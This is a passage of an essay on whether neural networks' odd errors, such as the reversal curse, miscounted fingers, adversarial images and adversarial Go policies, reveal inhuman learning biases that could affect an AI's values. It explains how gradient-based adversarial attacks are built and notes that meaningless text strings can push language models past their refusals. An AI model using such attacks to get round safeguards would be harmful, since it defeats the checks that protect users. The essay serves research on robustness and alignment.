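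People partly share the models' difficulty with reversal, but its extreme form seems inhuman. People also find backward recall harder, and most recite the alphabet more slowly backwards. In one study that Berglund and colleagues cite, Li and Lewandowsky (1995) found that changing the visual layout of the material affected only backward recall, which suggests that forward and backward recall rely on partly separate mechanisms. Other primates often fail to reverse an association that they learned in one order. But the experiments on people mostly concern sequences, and a fact about Tom Cruise's mother is a pair. Michael Kahana reported in *Associative symmetry and memory theory* (2002) that people recall word pairs about equally well in either direction. Berglund and colleagues knew of no case in which people show an ordering effect as stark as a fall from 97% to zero.

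These numbers all come from models that are now several generations old. It is hard to say how often current models fail this way, because their training data include most popular facts in both orders, which can hide the failure without removing it.

A less famous experiment by Berglund and colleagues is closer to the subject of values because it involved instructions about how to behave. They trained Llama models on statements such as "Answer this question with that answer". On new questions, the models followed such instructions more than 80% of the time, but they did so less than 7% of the time when the instruction put the answer first, as in "Answer with that when you see this question". Word order strongly affected whether the models followed an instruction, even though the content was identical. This gives developers some reason to care about word order when they train a model on documents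 about how it should act.

### Sorting the causes

| Error | Main cause | Contributing cause | Human counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra fingers in drawings | Architecture | Data | None in drawing; a loose one in embryos |
| The usual count for an altered picture | Inductive bias | Data | Mild, mostly under time pressure |
| Miscounted letters | Input format | Data | Missed letters in common words |
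| 9.11 judged larger than 9.9 | Data | Input format | Common in schoolchildren |
| Facts recalled in one direction | Training objective | Architecture | Partial, mostly for sequences |

The categories overlap. Kamb and Ganguli call locality an inductive bias, which is correct in the broad sense that includes the network's design and training procedure. So a better test for each cause is whether it would also affect how a model learns what honesty requires.

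Locality fails this test. It is a real and quite inhuman bias, but it is found in image-generating networks, and as Quanta Magazine notes, large language models don't rely on it. The tokenizer fails too, since hardly anything about honesty depends on how words are spelled. The decimal error does somewhat better. The model applied a rule from one setting in another, and something similar could happen with values. For example, a model that has read a lot about haggling might treat a plain question about an invoice as a move in a negotiation, though a person could easily make the same mistake.

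The reversal failure is at least partly relevant to values because models learn about honesty through the same next-word training that stores facts in one direction. A model might therefore explain honesty when asked but fail to think of it when a situation calls for it. However, people write about honesty in many different orders, and the reversal failure tends to disappear when training text presents a fact in both orders.

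The altered pictures are the strongest case, and a similar error could occur when a supplier's program asks a model whether an invoice is correct. The usual answer is yes, so a model that prefers the familiar answer to the details in front of it might confirm the bill for nine crates for the same reason that it sees five fingers. That would be bad for the supplier, but the value behind it would not be alien, because the model would be applying a conventional response to an unusual case. Whether such mistakes leave a system's intentions intact is a separate question. If this bias does carry over from counting to conduct, it is more a reason to expect overly conventional values in unusual cases than to expect strange ones.

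### What a fading error can show

In August 2026, several Claude models were still miscounting a hand with six digits. In October, an internal Claude model found the core of an algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* reports that the model found it with no human input. OpenAI released its own refutation the same month, with a machine-checked proof, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

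This rules out the idea that miscounting shows a generally low level of ability. It also makes it hard to compare these systems to humans at an early stage of development, since a child who miscounts fingers can't refute conjectures in complexity theory. Particular weak spots come and go, but models seem to keep having weak spots that nobody would expect from their strengths. This gives some support to Krueger's view that traits which usually occur together can occur separately in models.

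When developers patch an error, its disappearance doesn't show whether the model's inductive bias has changed. A model that now spells words out before counting letters, for example, is working from better input. We have reason to think its bias has changed only if it gets better at cases nobody trained it on.

We can find out by testing similar cases that are too obscure for anyone to have patched, such as a rabbit with four ears. The results so far are mixed. Alzahrani and colleagues found that larger models did better on altered pictures in all but one model family. A year earlier, Vo and colleagues had found that larger models did worse in the two families they compared. The best open model in the newer tests got 64.6% of the altered pictures right, far below human accuracy. Models therefore still tend to give the usual count, even if they no longer do so in the most famous example, though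 this tendency may be weakening.

Current models no longer make most of the mistakes that models made in 2023 and 2024, but this gives little reassurance about their values, because an error can fade while the trait that caused it remains.

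## Do adversarial images show that models have different concepts from ours?

Adversarial images, which networks misread although people see nothing wrong, have been a problem for more than a decade, whereas errors like miscounted fingers appear and disappear from one generation of models to the next. Adversarial images are Krueger's main evidence for "alien concepts", but one of Krueger's readers suspected something closer to a fault in perception. There is now enough evidence to partly decide between these two explanations.

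### How to fool an image recogniser

During training, a program computes the loss, a number that is large when the network's answer is wrong. It then works out how a small change to each of the network's weights would affect the loss. The list of those effects is called the gradient. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which to nudge each pixel to make the answer worse. Formally, the attacker looks for a change δ that solves

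maximise L(x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i,

where x is the picture, y its correct label, L the loss and ε a small limit. The usual method takes many small steps along the gradient and trims any value that goes over the limit. A common limit is 8/255, which lets each red, green or blue value move by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255.

Such small changes matter because there are so many of them. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, uses 3,072 colour values per picture. Suppose a network's score for "cat" were a weighted sum of those values, with every weight of the same size w. Changing each value by 8/255 in whichever direction raises the score would add about 96w. Changing each by the same amount in a random direction would typically shift the score by less than 2w, because most of the changes would cancel out. Real networks are more complicated,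 but this is roughly why they withstand random noise but not directed noise.

An adversarial patch is a visible version of the attack. The attacker changes only a small region of the image but can change it as much as they like. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) describes a colourful sticker that makes networks label a banana as a toaster, and noise in one corner of a photograph that makes them label a daisy as a jaguar. The sticker looks quite like a toaster, which makes the first error less mysterious.

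### Cues that people ignore

One well-supported explanation is that networks use real patterns that people ignore. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to average zero across the data. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, which means the feature tends to point to the right label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every picture. Pointed ears are probably a robustly useful feature of cats, while a faint, fine-grained pattern can be useful without being robust. Ordinary training favours both kinds of feature because both reduce the loss.

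The team tested this by training a network on pictures that people would consider mislabelled. For each CIFAR-10 picture, they chose a new label at random, altered the picture imperceptibly until an ordinary network gave that label, and then relabelled the picture to match. To a person, the resulting training set would show dogs labelled as trucks and frogs labelled as ships. A new network trained only on this set classified 63.3% of normal pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

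In a harder version, all the pictures of one kind, such as dogs, got the same wrong label. A network that learned from the visible shapes would apply those wrong labels to normal pictures, but the trained network labeled 43.7% of them correctly. The invisible changes must therefore have carried information that also helps identify real dogs and trucks. This also explains why a picture that fools one network often fools others, since networks trained on similar pictures learn similar patterns.

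A dog that knows its owner by smell has a comparable weakness. A stranger in the owner's coat might fool it for a moment, though a person would see the difference at once. We wouldn't conclude that the dog has an alien concept of its owner, because it picks out the same person we do, using different evidence. Ilyas and colleagues take a similar view of networks. They regard adversarial examples as a fundamentally human phenomenon, because nothing in the data marks the patterns that people use as the proper ones.

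Some attacks don't use real patterns. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the nonsense-label experiment and got broadly similar results (62.0% and 33.4%). They then trained four more copies of the attacked network, each from a different random starting point. If an altered picture changes the copies' answers too, it probably exploits a pattern in the data. If it changes only the original network's answer, it exploits a quirk of that network's weights, which they call an adversarial bug.

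Networks trained on pictures altered to exploit such bugs learned essentially nothing about normal pictures, scoring 11.3% and 7.8%. Small random changes, such as a rotation or a crop, restored the correct label for about 86% of these pictures. Weak attacks often relied on bugs, but at the usual limit of 8/255, nearly all successful attacks on an ordinary network exploited patterns in the data.

Another possible explanation is the way networks learn in spaces with thousands of dimensions. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an online essay about adversarial examples, describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues with two many-dimensional spheres, one inside the other, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, a network identified which sphere a point was on without a single error in ten million new points. But its boundary between the spheres was in the wrong place along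 most axes, so an attacker could still find errors. A person would have needed far fewer points to notice that every one was either 1 or 1.3 from the center, a simple rule that would have classified all points correctly.

These explanations are compatible, and researchers haven't agreed on how much each contributes. Premise 2 is the claim that inhuman errors reveal an inhuman inductive bias. A preference for fine-grained patterns is that kind of bias, but a bug in one set of weights is weak evidence about how networks learn in general.

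Crawford and colleagues also have evidence that this preference comes partly from the learner and not only from the data. Ilyas and colleagues had built a set of pictures meant to keep only the robust patterns. In the replication, an ordinary network trained on such a set got 42.2% of pictures right under attacks limited to 3/255, compared with 3.7% after normal training. At 8/255 it got 2.0% right. The network was using fragile patterns even though its training data were supposed to exclude them.

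### Can people be fooled too?

Zhou and Firestone tested whether people can see what networks see in adversarial images. They told people that a machine had labelled some odd images, and asked them to guess the labels. The first of their eight experiments used 48 abstract patterns that a network had taken for things such as pinwheels and bagels. People chose the network's label over a random one 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most people also beat chance when the alternative was the network's second choice, when all 48 labels were on the screen, and when the images looked like television static.

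"Humans can decipher adversarial images" suggests that the networks' answers seem bizarre partly because a network has to pick a label from a fixed list. People can see that a cloud looks like a dog without taking it for one, but the network has no way to express that distinction.

In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data and ran five new experiments. They found that agreement between people and networks was much weaker and more variable than the earlier paper had suggested. It depended on which images the experimenters chose, and there was no agreement for some well-known kinds of adversarial image.

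Much of the dispute was about how to measure agreement. Zhou and Firestone had mostly reported the share of people who agreed with the network more often than chance. With 48 labels to choose from, this measure counts a person who agrees with the network on two images the same as a person who agrees on all 48. Firestone, who reviewed Dujmović and colleagues' paper for the journal eLife, defended the measure by arguing that if 95% of people on a diet lose some weight, the diet is not totally ineffective, however little they lose. Zhou and Firestone had set out to refute a claim that such images were "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", and they did. But even slight agreement is enough to refute that claim, and it doesn't show that people and networks see the images in the same way.

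The reviewers also pointed out that a comparison between networks trained on different collections of pictures was missing. If two such networks disagreed with each other about these images, a person's disagreement with one of them would be weak evidence of a specifically inhuman concept.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found a more direct way to make adversarial images for people. Nobody can compute the gradient of a human brain, so they used neural networks to guide the changes to each picture. Some networks were ordinary, and others had gone through adversarial training, in which developers attack a network throughout its training and teach it to give the right label anyway. People saw each altered picture for a fifth of a second, then chose one of nine kinds of animal.

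Image changes designed to fool an ordinary network had almost no effect on people, but changes of the same size designed to fool a hardened network made people give a different answer about 90% of the time. When the changes targeted a particular wrong animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected by chance. Longer viewing, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also found that people are somewhat susceptible to such changes.

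These results count against the idea that the difference is purely sensory. Zhou and Firestone had suggested that people miss some attacks only because the changes are too small for their eyes to resolve. But the largest changes in the experiments by Gaziv and colleagues typically shifted each colour value by about 20 out of 255, which should be visible as grain. People could presumably see the grain that fooled the ordinary network, but they didn't treat it as evidence about the animal.

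Hardening removed most of this difference without changing the network's architecture. The people still needed changes about twice as large as the hardened networks did. So the ordinary network's inductive bias is unlike ours, as premise 2 claims, but developers can make it much more like ours by changing the training.

The people in these experiments may not have been fooled. If an attack on a picture of a dog adds enough catlike features, "cat" may be a reasonable answer. The experiments are better evidence that people and networks hardened against attacks use similar cues than that people share the weakness of ordinary networks.

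### How much counts as a cat?

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, make the boldest case that networks and people have different concepts. (Ganguli also co-wrote the theory of extra fingers.) They define a network's perceptual manifold for a category c as the set of all pictures that the network confidently puts in that category:

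PM(c) = {x : p(c | x) > 0.9}.

Here p(c | x) is the probability the network gives to category c for picture x, and x can be any combination of pixel values, including ones no camera would produce. Sampling this set for "cat" starts from random static and follows the gradient until the network gives "cat" a probability above 90%.

They then estimate how many dimensions the samples spread across. One of their measures, the participation ratio, is

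(Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance of the samples along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. Their other measure uses the distances between neighbouring samples and gives only a lower bound for the networks.

| Pictures and measure | Ordinary network's category | Real photographs in a category |
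|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (3,072 values), participation ratio | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CIFAR-10, distances between neighbours | at least 500 | about 20 |
| ImageNet (150,528 values), participation ratio | over 130,000 | about 20 |

They got similar results for CLIP, a model that matches pictures to descriptions. The set of pictures it matched to a string of gibberish had as many dimensions as the set it matched to "a photo of a bedroom". Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, they conclude that networks confidently accept exponentially many pictures that people would reject.

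If this is right, it explains adversarial images geometrically. A set of "cats" that extends in nearly every direction will pass close to any picture of a dog. In a simplified model, where the set is a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space, the expected squared distance from a random picture to the set includes the term (D − d)/6, which shrinks as d grows. For CIFAR-10, this model's expected squared distance falls from about 500 for a set with few dimensions to about 50 for one that fills the space.

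They tested the explanation on 18 networks that ranged from fragile to fairly resistant. As predicted, networks that kept more of their accuracy under attack had sets with fewer dimensions, and random pictures were further from those sets. Even the most resistant networks had participation ratios of about 250. Samples looked like recognisable animals only for a few categories with unusually low dimensions, such as horses and deer in one of the most resistant networks. But the link between dimension and resistance was a correlation, and adversarial training may separately lower dimension and raise resistance.

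Salvatore and colleagues warn that alignment, making AI systems act on human values and intentions, may be even harder than making their perception reliable, which researchers have failed to do after a decade of work. Good behaviour, like reliable perception, has to hold across an exponentially large space of inputs.

Their main comparison, though, is between any image that a search starting from static can get the network to accept and natural photographs, which are only a tiny part of what people would accept as pictures of cats. For example, a photograph of a cat that fills a quarter of an ImageNet-sized frame, with random static around it, is still a picture of a cat, and the static alone can vary in about 113,000 independent ways.

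A fair comparison would run the same search on people, and one experiment by Gaziv and colleagues comes fairly close. They started from random static and used networks to guide small changes to it. People then picked the intended animal about 70% of the time. The changes were at most 30 in straight-line distance in pixel space, while two random patterns of static are typically about 158 apart. By this measure, pictures that people will call a dog also come surprisingly close to random static. The evidence is rough because people had to choose one of nine animals and weren't asked how sure they were. But it suggests that much of the gap between 20 and 130,000 may come from how the samples were chosen.

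Some of the gap is surely real, because ordinary networks' concepts are far broader than ours. Their samples look like pure static, which no person would confidently call a cat. But the difference appears in pictures that hardly ever occur unless somebody searches for them. On normal CIFAR-10 photographs, the ordinary network in this study agreed with the human labels about 95% of the time.

### Do more human-like networks resist attack?

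If odd errors were a sign of a generally inhuman learner, networks that resemble people in other ways should be harder to fool. Hoak, Li and McDaniel tested this in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* with 144 networks and 105 benchmarks. Some benchmarks compare a network's activity with recordings from the visual cortex, some compare its answers with people's, and the rest test its performance on tasks such as recognising distorted pictures.

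The networks' average human-likeness was a poor predictor of their accuracy under attack. Under the weakest attack, average similarity to the brain recordings explained 9% of the variation in accuracy, and average similarity to human behaviour explained 6%. Under the strongest attack, those figures fell to 3% and 0%, and neither was statistically significant.

Some individual benchmarks better predicted resistance to adversarial images. Networks tended to be more resistant if they processed texture more like the visual cortex does, or if they relied on an object's shape when its shape and texture conflicted. The resistant networks also had similar patterns of scores across the benchmarks, while the patterns of many fragile networks varied widely, which suggests that networks can be fragile in many ways.

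In this study, knowing how human-like a network's vision is on average barely helped to predict whether small changes to a picture would fool it. This result counts against treating each odd error as a sample of one inhuman psychology. A single visual error is probably not a much better guide to something as remote from vision as honesty. The evidence is limited, because the attacks were very weak, at most 1/255, and the results are only correlations among existing networks.

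### Will the squiggles go away?

In 2018 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disagreed about whether flaws like these would last, in an exchange quoted in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. Yudkowsky thought that gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, could produce human-level abilities but would leave "weird squiggles" in whatever it learned. By this he meant inputs that look ordinary but get the wrong label. He expected that, by the time anyone was trying to build general AI, every competitive training method would still leave squiggles that a powerful intelligence could find, and that more computing power alone would not remove them.

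Christiano replied that a network probably needs more capacity, and therefore more data, to get every small variation of a picture right than to get most of them right. He thought adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

The evidence from vision partly supports each of them. Under attacks limited to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, ordinary networks get almost nothing right, while one of the most resistant networks that Salvatore and colleagues tested got 71% right. The kind of training Christiano had in mind produced that large improvement. But 71% is still a poor score for sorting tiny pictures into ten categories, after more than a decade of work on the problem.

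Stronger attacks lower the scores further. The accuracy of Crawford and colleagues' hardened network fell from 61.6% at 8/255 to 14.2% at 16/255 and 1.4% at 32/255. Some of those failures may not be due to squiggles, because changes that large can alter what a picture shows. Hardening also lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures to 87.8%, compared with 94.1% for an ordinary network.

The board game Go offers a test with KataGo, a program that is superhuman when it can search ahead. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained to beat it. During training, this opponent used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The opponent loses even to amateurs, but the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, reports that it won all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that played without searching ahead. That version is about as strong as a top-100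 European professional.

The opponent forms a group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them, and it keeps rating its position as winning for many moves after the ring is lost. The strategy also works against at least five other superhuman programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

Defences have helped only partly. Since December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, has started about one in a thousand of its training games from positions where this attack is under way. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the resulting networks beat the original attacker but lose to a retrained one. According to *Beyond the Board* (2024), an attacker won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version when KataGo used 4,096 steps of search per move, and 27% when it used 65,536. A different attack, in which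 KataGo gives away two stones for no apparent reason, won 91% of games at 512 steps.

All the affected programs used convolutional networks, so the researchers tested whether that architecture caused the flaw by training a program that used a vision transformer instead. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the original attack worked on this program too, so the flaw doesn't depend on convolutional networks. A more likely cause is that these programs learn mostly by playing against themselves, which may rarely produce such rings. KataGo's rule for judging whether a group is safe works in almost all ordinary positions but fails in one that its training hardly covered. This is an example of premise 1 in a system with superhuman skill.

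So far, the squiggles have persisted, as Yudkowsky predicted, though adversarial training has reduced them, as Christiano predicted. Neither has clearly won, partly because Christiano's prediction requires "enough" capacity and data, and he didn't say in his reply how much that was.

### From pictures to honesty

Adversarial images matter for values mainly because, as Ilyas and colleagues point out, training favours any cue that predicts the right answer, whether or not people would consider it relevant. This isn't specific to images. In the invoice example, the presence of a person was such a cue for honesty, and a language model could learn to rely on it just as an image recogniser learns to rely on faint patterns. Adversarial images can't show whether language models do this. Language models do have a related weakness, since meaningless strings of text can make them comply with requests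 they would otherwise refuse.

Adversarial training may be harder to apply to values than to pictures. It relies on the assumption that a tiny change to a picture leaves the right label unchanged, so a program can produce millions of altered pictures without anyone having to label them. One commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* pointed out that the same assumption can't be made for judgements about how good a situation is. Suppose a supplier delivers ten crates and a billing program is asked whether the invoice matches the delivery. Changing the number on the invoice from nine to ten makes "yes" an honest answer instead of a false one. Replacing the program with a person changes far more of the text but leaves the honest answer the same. Developers would therefore need people to judge the altered cases, which is slow and expensive, and the commenter worried that human judgement may have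 adversarial examples of its own.

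## How alike are human and machine errors and learning biases when measured?

Attackers build adversarial pictures to fool networks and not people, so these pictures make the two look as different as possible. A fairer test compares all the mistakes people and machines make on the same ordinary or moderately hard tasks. If premise 2 is right and a model's inductive bias is unlike ours, the difference should appear in those mistakes too.

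### Scoring shared mistakes

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on quite different items. Error consistency is a score for how far they err on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two observers agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are p and q and their mistakes are unrelated, the expected agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

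Suppose a person and a network each label 90 of 100 pictures correctly, and both are wrong on 5 of the same pictures. Both are then right on 85, so the observed agreement is 0.90. The expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. If they were both wrong on only one picture, the observed agreement would also be 0.82 and κ would be 0.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer a more intuitive way to read κ. When two observers are equally accurate, κ is the share of answers one would have to copy from the other, answering the rest independently, to produce their overlap. In the example, the network behaves as if it copied 44% of the person's answers.

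This interpretation doesn't hold when the accuracies differ. If the person gets 90% right and the network 60%, κ can't exceed about 0.29, even if the network misses every picture the person misses. An observer who makes no mistakes always scores 0 against one who makes some. Low scores between people and machines can therefore partly reflect a difference in accuracy.

The score also ignores which wrong answer each observer gives. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* that two systems could have nearly the same accuracy even if one mistakes bears for cats and the other mistakes them for books. They propose a companion score, misclassification agreement, which measures how often two observers give the same wrong answer on the items both got wrong, corrected for chance.

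### Image recognition since 2020

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced error consistency (κ) for comparing people with networks. The researchers used existing data in which people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, and ran 16 standard convolutional networks on the same pictures. On pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, pairs of people had an average κ of 0.33. ResNet-50, a widely used network, scored 0.07 against people. AlexNet, from 2012, scored 0.08, so years of rising accuracy had brought no improvement on this measure.

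The networks were much more like each other than like people. CORnet-S, which its designers modelled on the primate visual system, scored 0.71 when compared with ResNet-50, but it matched people no better than ResNet-50 did.

Geirhos and colleagues caution that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient for similar strategies. Two sorting programs can return the same list every time using different steps. A low κ is therefore fairly good evidence that two observers work differently, if their accuracies are close, but a high κ is weaker evidence that they work alike.

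Klein and colleagues reanalysed a larger follow-up with 52 networks and 17 kinds of image distortion, and computed the confidence intervals that earlier work had left out. People were still clearly more consistent with each other than with networks, so that gap is probably real. The ranking of the networks was much less certain, because every network's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. In Brain-Score, a popular benchmark of how brain-like networks are, any of the top ten could have been second best on this measure. Small differences in human-likeness between models are therefore mostly noise unless the test is large. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, but many experiments have used a few hundred.

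In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) sorted the same kind of distorted pictures by how much harder the distortion made them for people. On mildly distorted pictures, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers did. On badly distorted pictures the order reversed, and the convolutional networks' κ fell to nearly zero on some distortions. Models trained on pictures with captions were the most consistently human-like, but no model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. Most of the models tested were older ones.

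Some newer models have closed the gap on at least one task. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models, including 23 closed commercial ones, on 80 black silhouettes that ten people had also labelled. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people. Four of those, led by Claude Opus 4.6, were about as consistent with people as people were with each other. The other 30 typically reached 78% of the human level of consistency.

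Silhouettes were already the pictures on which better networks erred more like people in 2020. The test also used only 80 pictures, so "about as consistent" has a wide margin of error. The shortfall of the other 30 models is also hard to interpret. Athreya and Malladi deny that it is an artefact of the score, but a model that makes very few mistakes can't share many with people. High accuracy doesn't fully explain the shortfall, though, because some of the 30 were as accurate as the leading four and still erred less like people.

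### Shape and texture

Pictures with conflicting shape and texture also reveal an inductive bias directly. An example would be the outline of a cat filled in with elephant skin. In ordinary photographs, the two cues nearly always point to the same animal, so a network could learn to rely on either. Its answer to the mixed picture shows which it prefers. Researchers summarise the preference as

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

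ResNet-50 and similar networks choose texture over shape on 70 to 80% of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). People overwhelmingly choose shape. Premise 2 is true for these networks, because they learned a different rule even though the same photographs would have supported the human one.

Later models moved closer to the human preference for shape. In 2023, Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues reported in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* that their very large network had a shape bias of 87%, compared with 96% for people. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models, which learn to produce pictures as well as classify them, also lean much more towards shape than older networks do. Changing how a network is trained can also increase its shape bias.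 *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) describes a marked shift towards shape when language guides the training, and *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that modelling the training pictures on what a developing child sees produced shape-based vision.

Shape bias is a cruder measure than it looks. It leaves out every picture for which the network names neither the shape nor the texture. A network that gives the shape answer for 100 pictures out of 1,000, the texture answer for 20 and something else for the rest therefore has a shape bias of 83%. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also shows that the texture in some test pictures carries traces of the shape of the object it came from. *Visual Anagrams* found that masking the texture in the background of the test pictures raised ordinary networks'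 scores about as much as special training for shape did. Part of the reported rise in shape bias may therefore come from the test.

One model can also make more human-like errors than another while having a less human-like bias. Convolutional networks prefer texture to shape and depend on texture more than vision transformers do, yet in tests by Xu, Dickens and colleagues, their errors on mildly distorted pictures were more like people's than the transformers' errors were. One possible reason is that shape and texture usually agree when a picture is only slightly damaged, so a rule based on either gives the same answers.

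### Abstract puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) tests how people and machines choose a rule from very few examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation. The solver has to work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid, drawing the answer cell by cell. Mistakes on ARC are more informative than mistakes on a multiple-choice test because many rules may fit some or all of the examples, and the solver has no list of answers to choose from.

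*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) collected attempts from 1,729 people on 800 puzzles and compared their errors with those of two systems built on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Wrong answers from people and from both systems differed from the correct grid in about 19% of cells on average, but a human error and a machine error on the same puzzle differed in about 25% of cells. Of people's wrong answers, 9 to 10% were copies of a grid on the screen, compared with 3.5% and 1.6% for the systems.

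They concluded that people and machines made substantially different errors. The 25% figure only weakly supports this, because they gave no comparable figure for two people who both got a puzzle wrong, and two people might differ just as much.

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, a newer analysis of the human data, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) looked for the mistaken rule behind each wrong answer. They started from a short program that solves the puzzle correctly. A language model proposed small edits to that program, and the team kept an edited version only if it produced exactly the same wrong grid. Each version they kept is a candidate for the rule that the solver followed. They found such a candidate for about half of the human errors and for 51 to 63% of the errors made by two open reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B.

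In one puzzle, the solver has to colour every shape blue except the odd one out, which should be red. The most common human error was to colour the rightmost shape red, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third. Picking the wrong feature in this way was the most common kind of error for people (45%) and for every model tested (43 to 64%). The mistaken rules of both people and models were also simpler than the correct ones, even after the team corrected for their method's tendency to shorten programs.

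People and models nevertheless failed on different puzzles. Their success rates across puzzles correlated at only 0.30 to 0.34, while the models' success rates correlated with each other at 0.49 to 0.82. Only about a dozen people tried each puzzle, and the resulting noise lowers the correlation between people and models, though probably not by enough to explain the difference. The errors themselves also differed, but less. Models inserted unnecessary arithmetic two to three times as often as people, and people more often left out a single step of drawing or colouring.

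The team ran GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of reasoning effort and trained simple classifiers to tell its errors from human errors on the same puzzle, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At low and medium effort, where the model was less accurate than people, the classifiers scored 0.68 to 0.77. At high effort they scored 0.57 to 0.63, which was not reliably better than chance. The model's weights were the same at all three levels, so a strange error pattern may reflect how much reasoning the model did as well as what kind of learner it is. This makes it harder to infer inductive bias from errors.

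### Shared weaknesses in reasoning

Language models make some of the same well-known logical errors as people. Many people accept the argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are flowers. The same argument about dogs is obviously invalid, but people miss the flaw in the roses version because its conclusion is true. Psychologists call this a content effect. Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues found it in large language models on several classic tasks in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (2022). Like people, the models reasoned better when the logical answer was also believable.

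Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, found similar effects in everyday situations. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short scenarios with two possible endings. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. People and models often missed that the soup is not on the stove. People averaged 71%. A second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same question again, so inattention doesn't explain the result.

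Gemma-4-12b, which averaged 61%, matched people's answers best. Across question types, its preference for the right ending correlated with human accuracy at 0.89. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87%, well above the human average, and matched people less closely. The more capable models were less humanlike here because they made fewer of the mistakes people make, which is little reason to worry about how they learn.

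Studdiford and Lupyan also looked inside models for the source of the resemblance. Some neurons responded mainly to the specific content of a scenario, such as soup or a painting, and others to its abstract structure. Disturbing the content-sensitive neurons disproportionately affected how closely the models' answers matched people's. This partly addresses the caution that similar errors need not come from similar strategies, although nobody can run the same experiment on the human participants.

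Research on causal reasoning comes closest to testing premise 1, because it examines which of two rules a reasoner prefers when the evidence supports both. In a standard experiment, a machine lights up when certain objects are placed on it, and participants must work out whether one such object is enough or two are needed together. Adults tend to assume that one is enough, even when the evidence supports the other rule equally well or better, while young children are more open to both rules. *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen et al., 2025) found that language models share the adult preference, across model families and sizes. Because the models' inferences resembled those of adults rather than children, the result also counts against treating odd errors as signs of an early stage of human development.

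These experiments have a limitation that matters for values, because they tested how models reason about evidence in a prompt, while premise 3 concerns what models learn from training. The two can differ sharply, as GPT-3's reversal failures showed. A model that weighs evidence in a prompt as an adult would may still learn an unusual rule from thousands of training examples.

### Human-like until the picture turns over

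Reading other people's feelings is closer to moral judgement than sorting silhouettes is. Strachan, Pansardi and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes*, asked people and GPT-4o to look at photographs of the area around a person's eyes and choose which of four words best described what the person was thinking or feeling. When the photographs were upright, GPT-4o was more accurate than people, and its mistakes were fairly similar to theirs. Both tended to mistake a threatening look for an angry one.

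The team then turned the photographs upside down. People became somewhat less accurate but made much the same kinds of mistake. GPT-4o fell below chance on the newer of the two sets, which appeared after the model's training data ended. It now consistently labelled the threatening look as scared, the mistake people were least likely to make.

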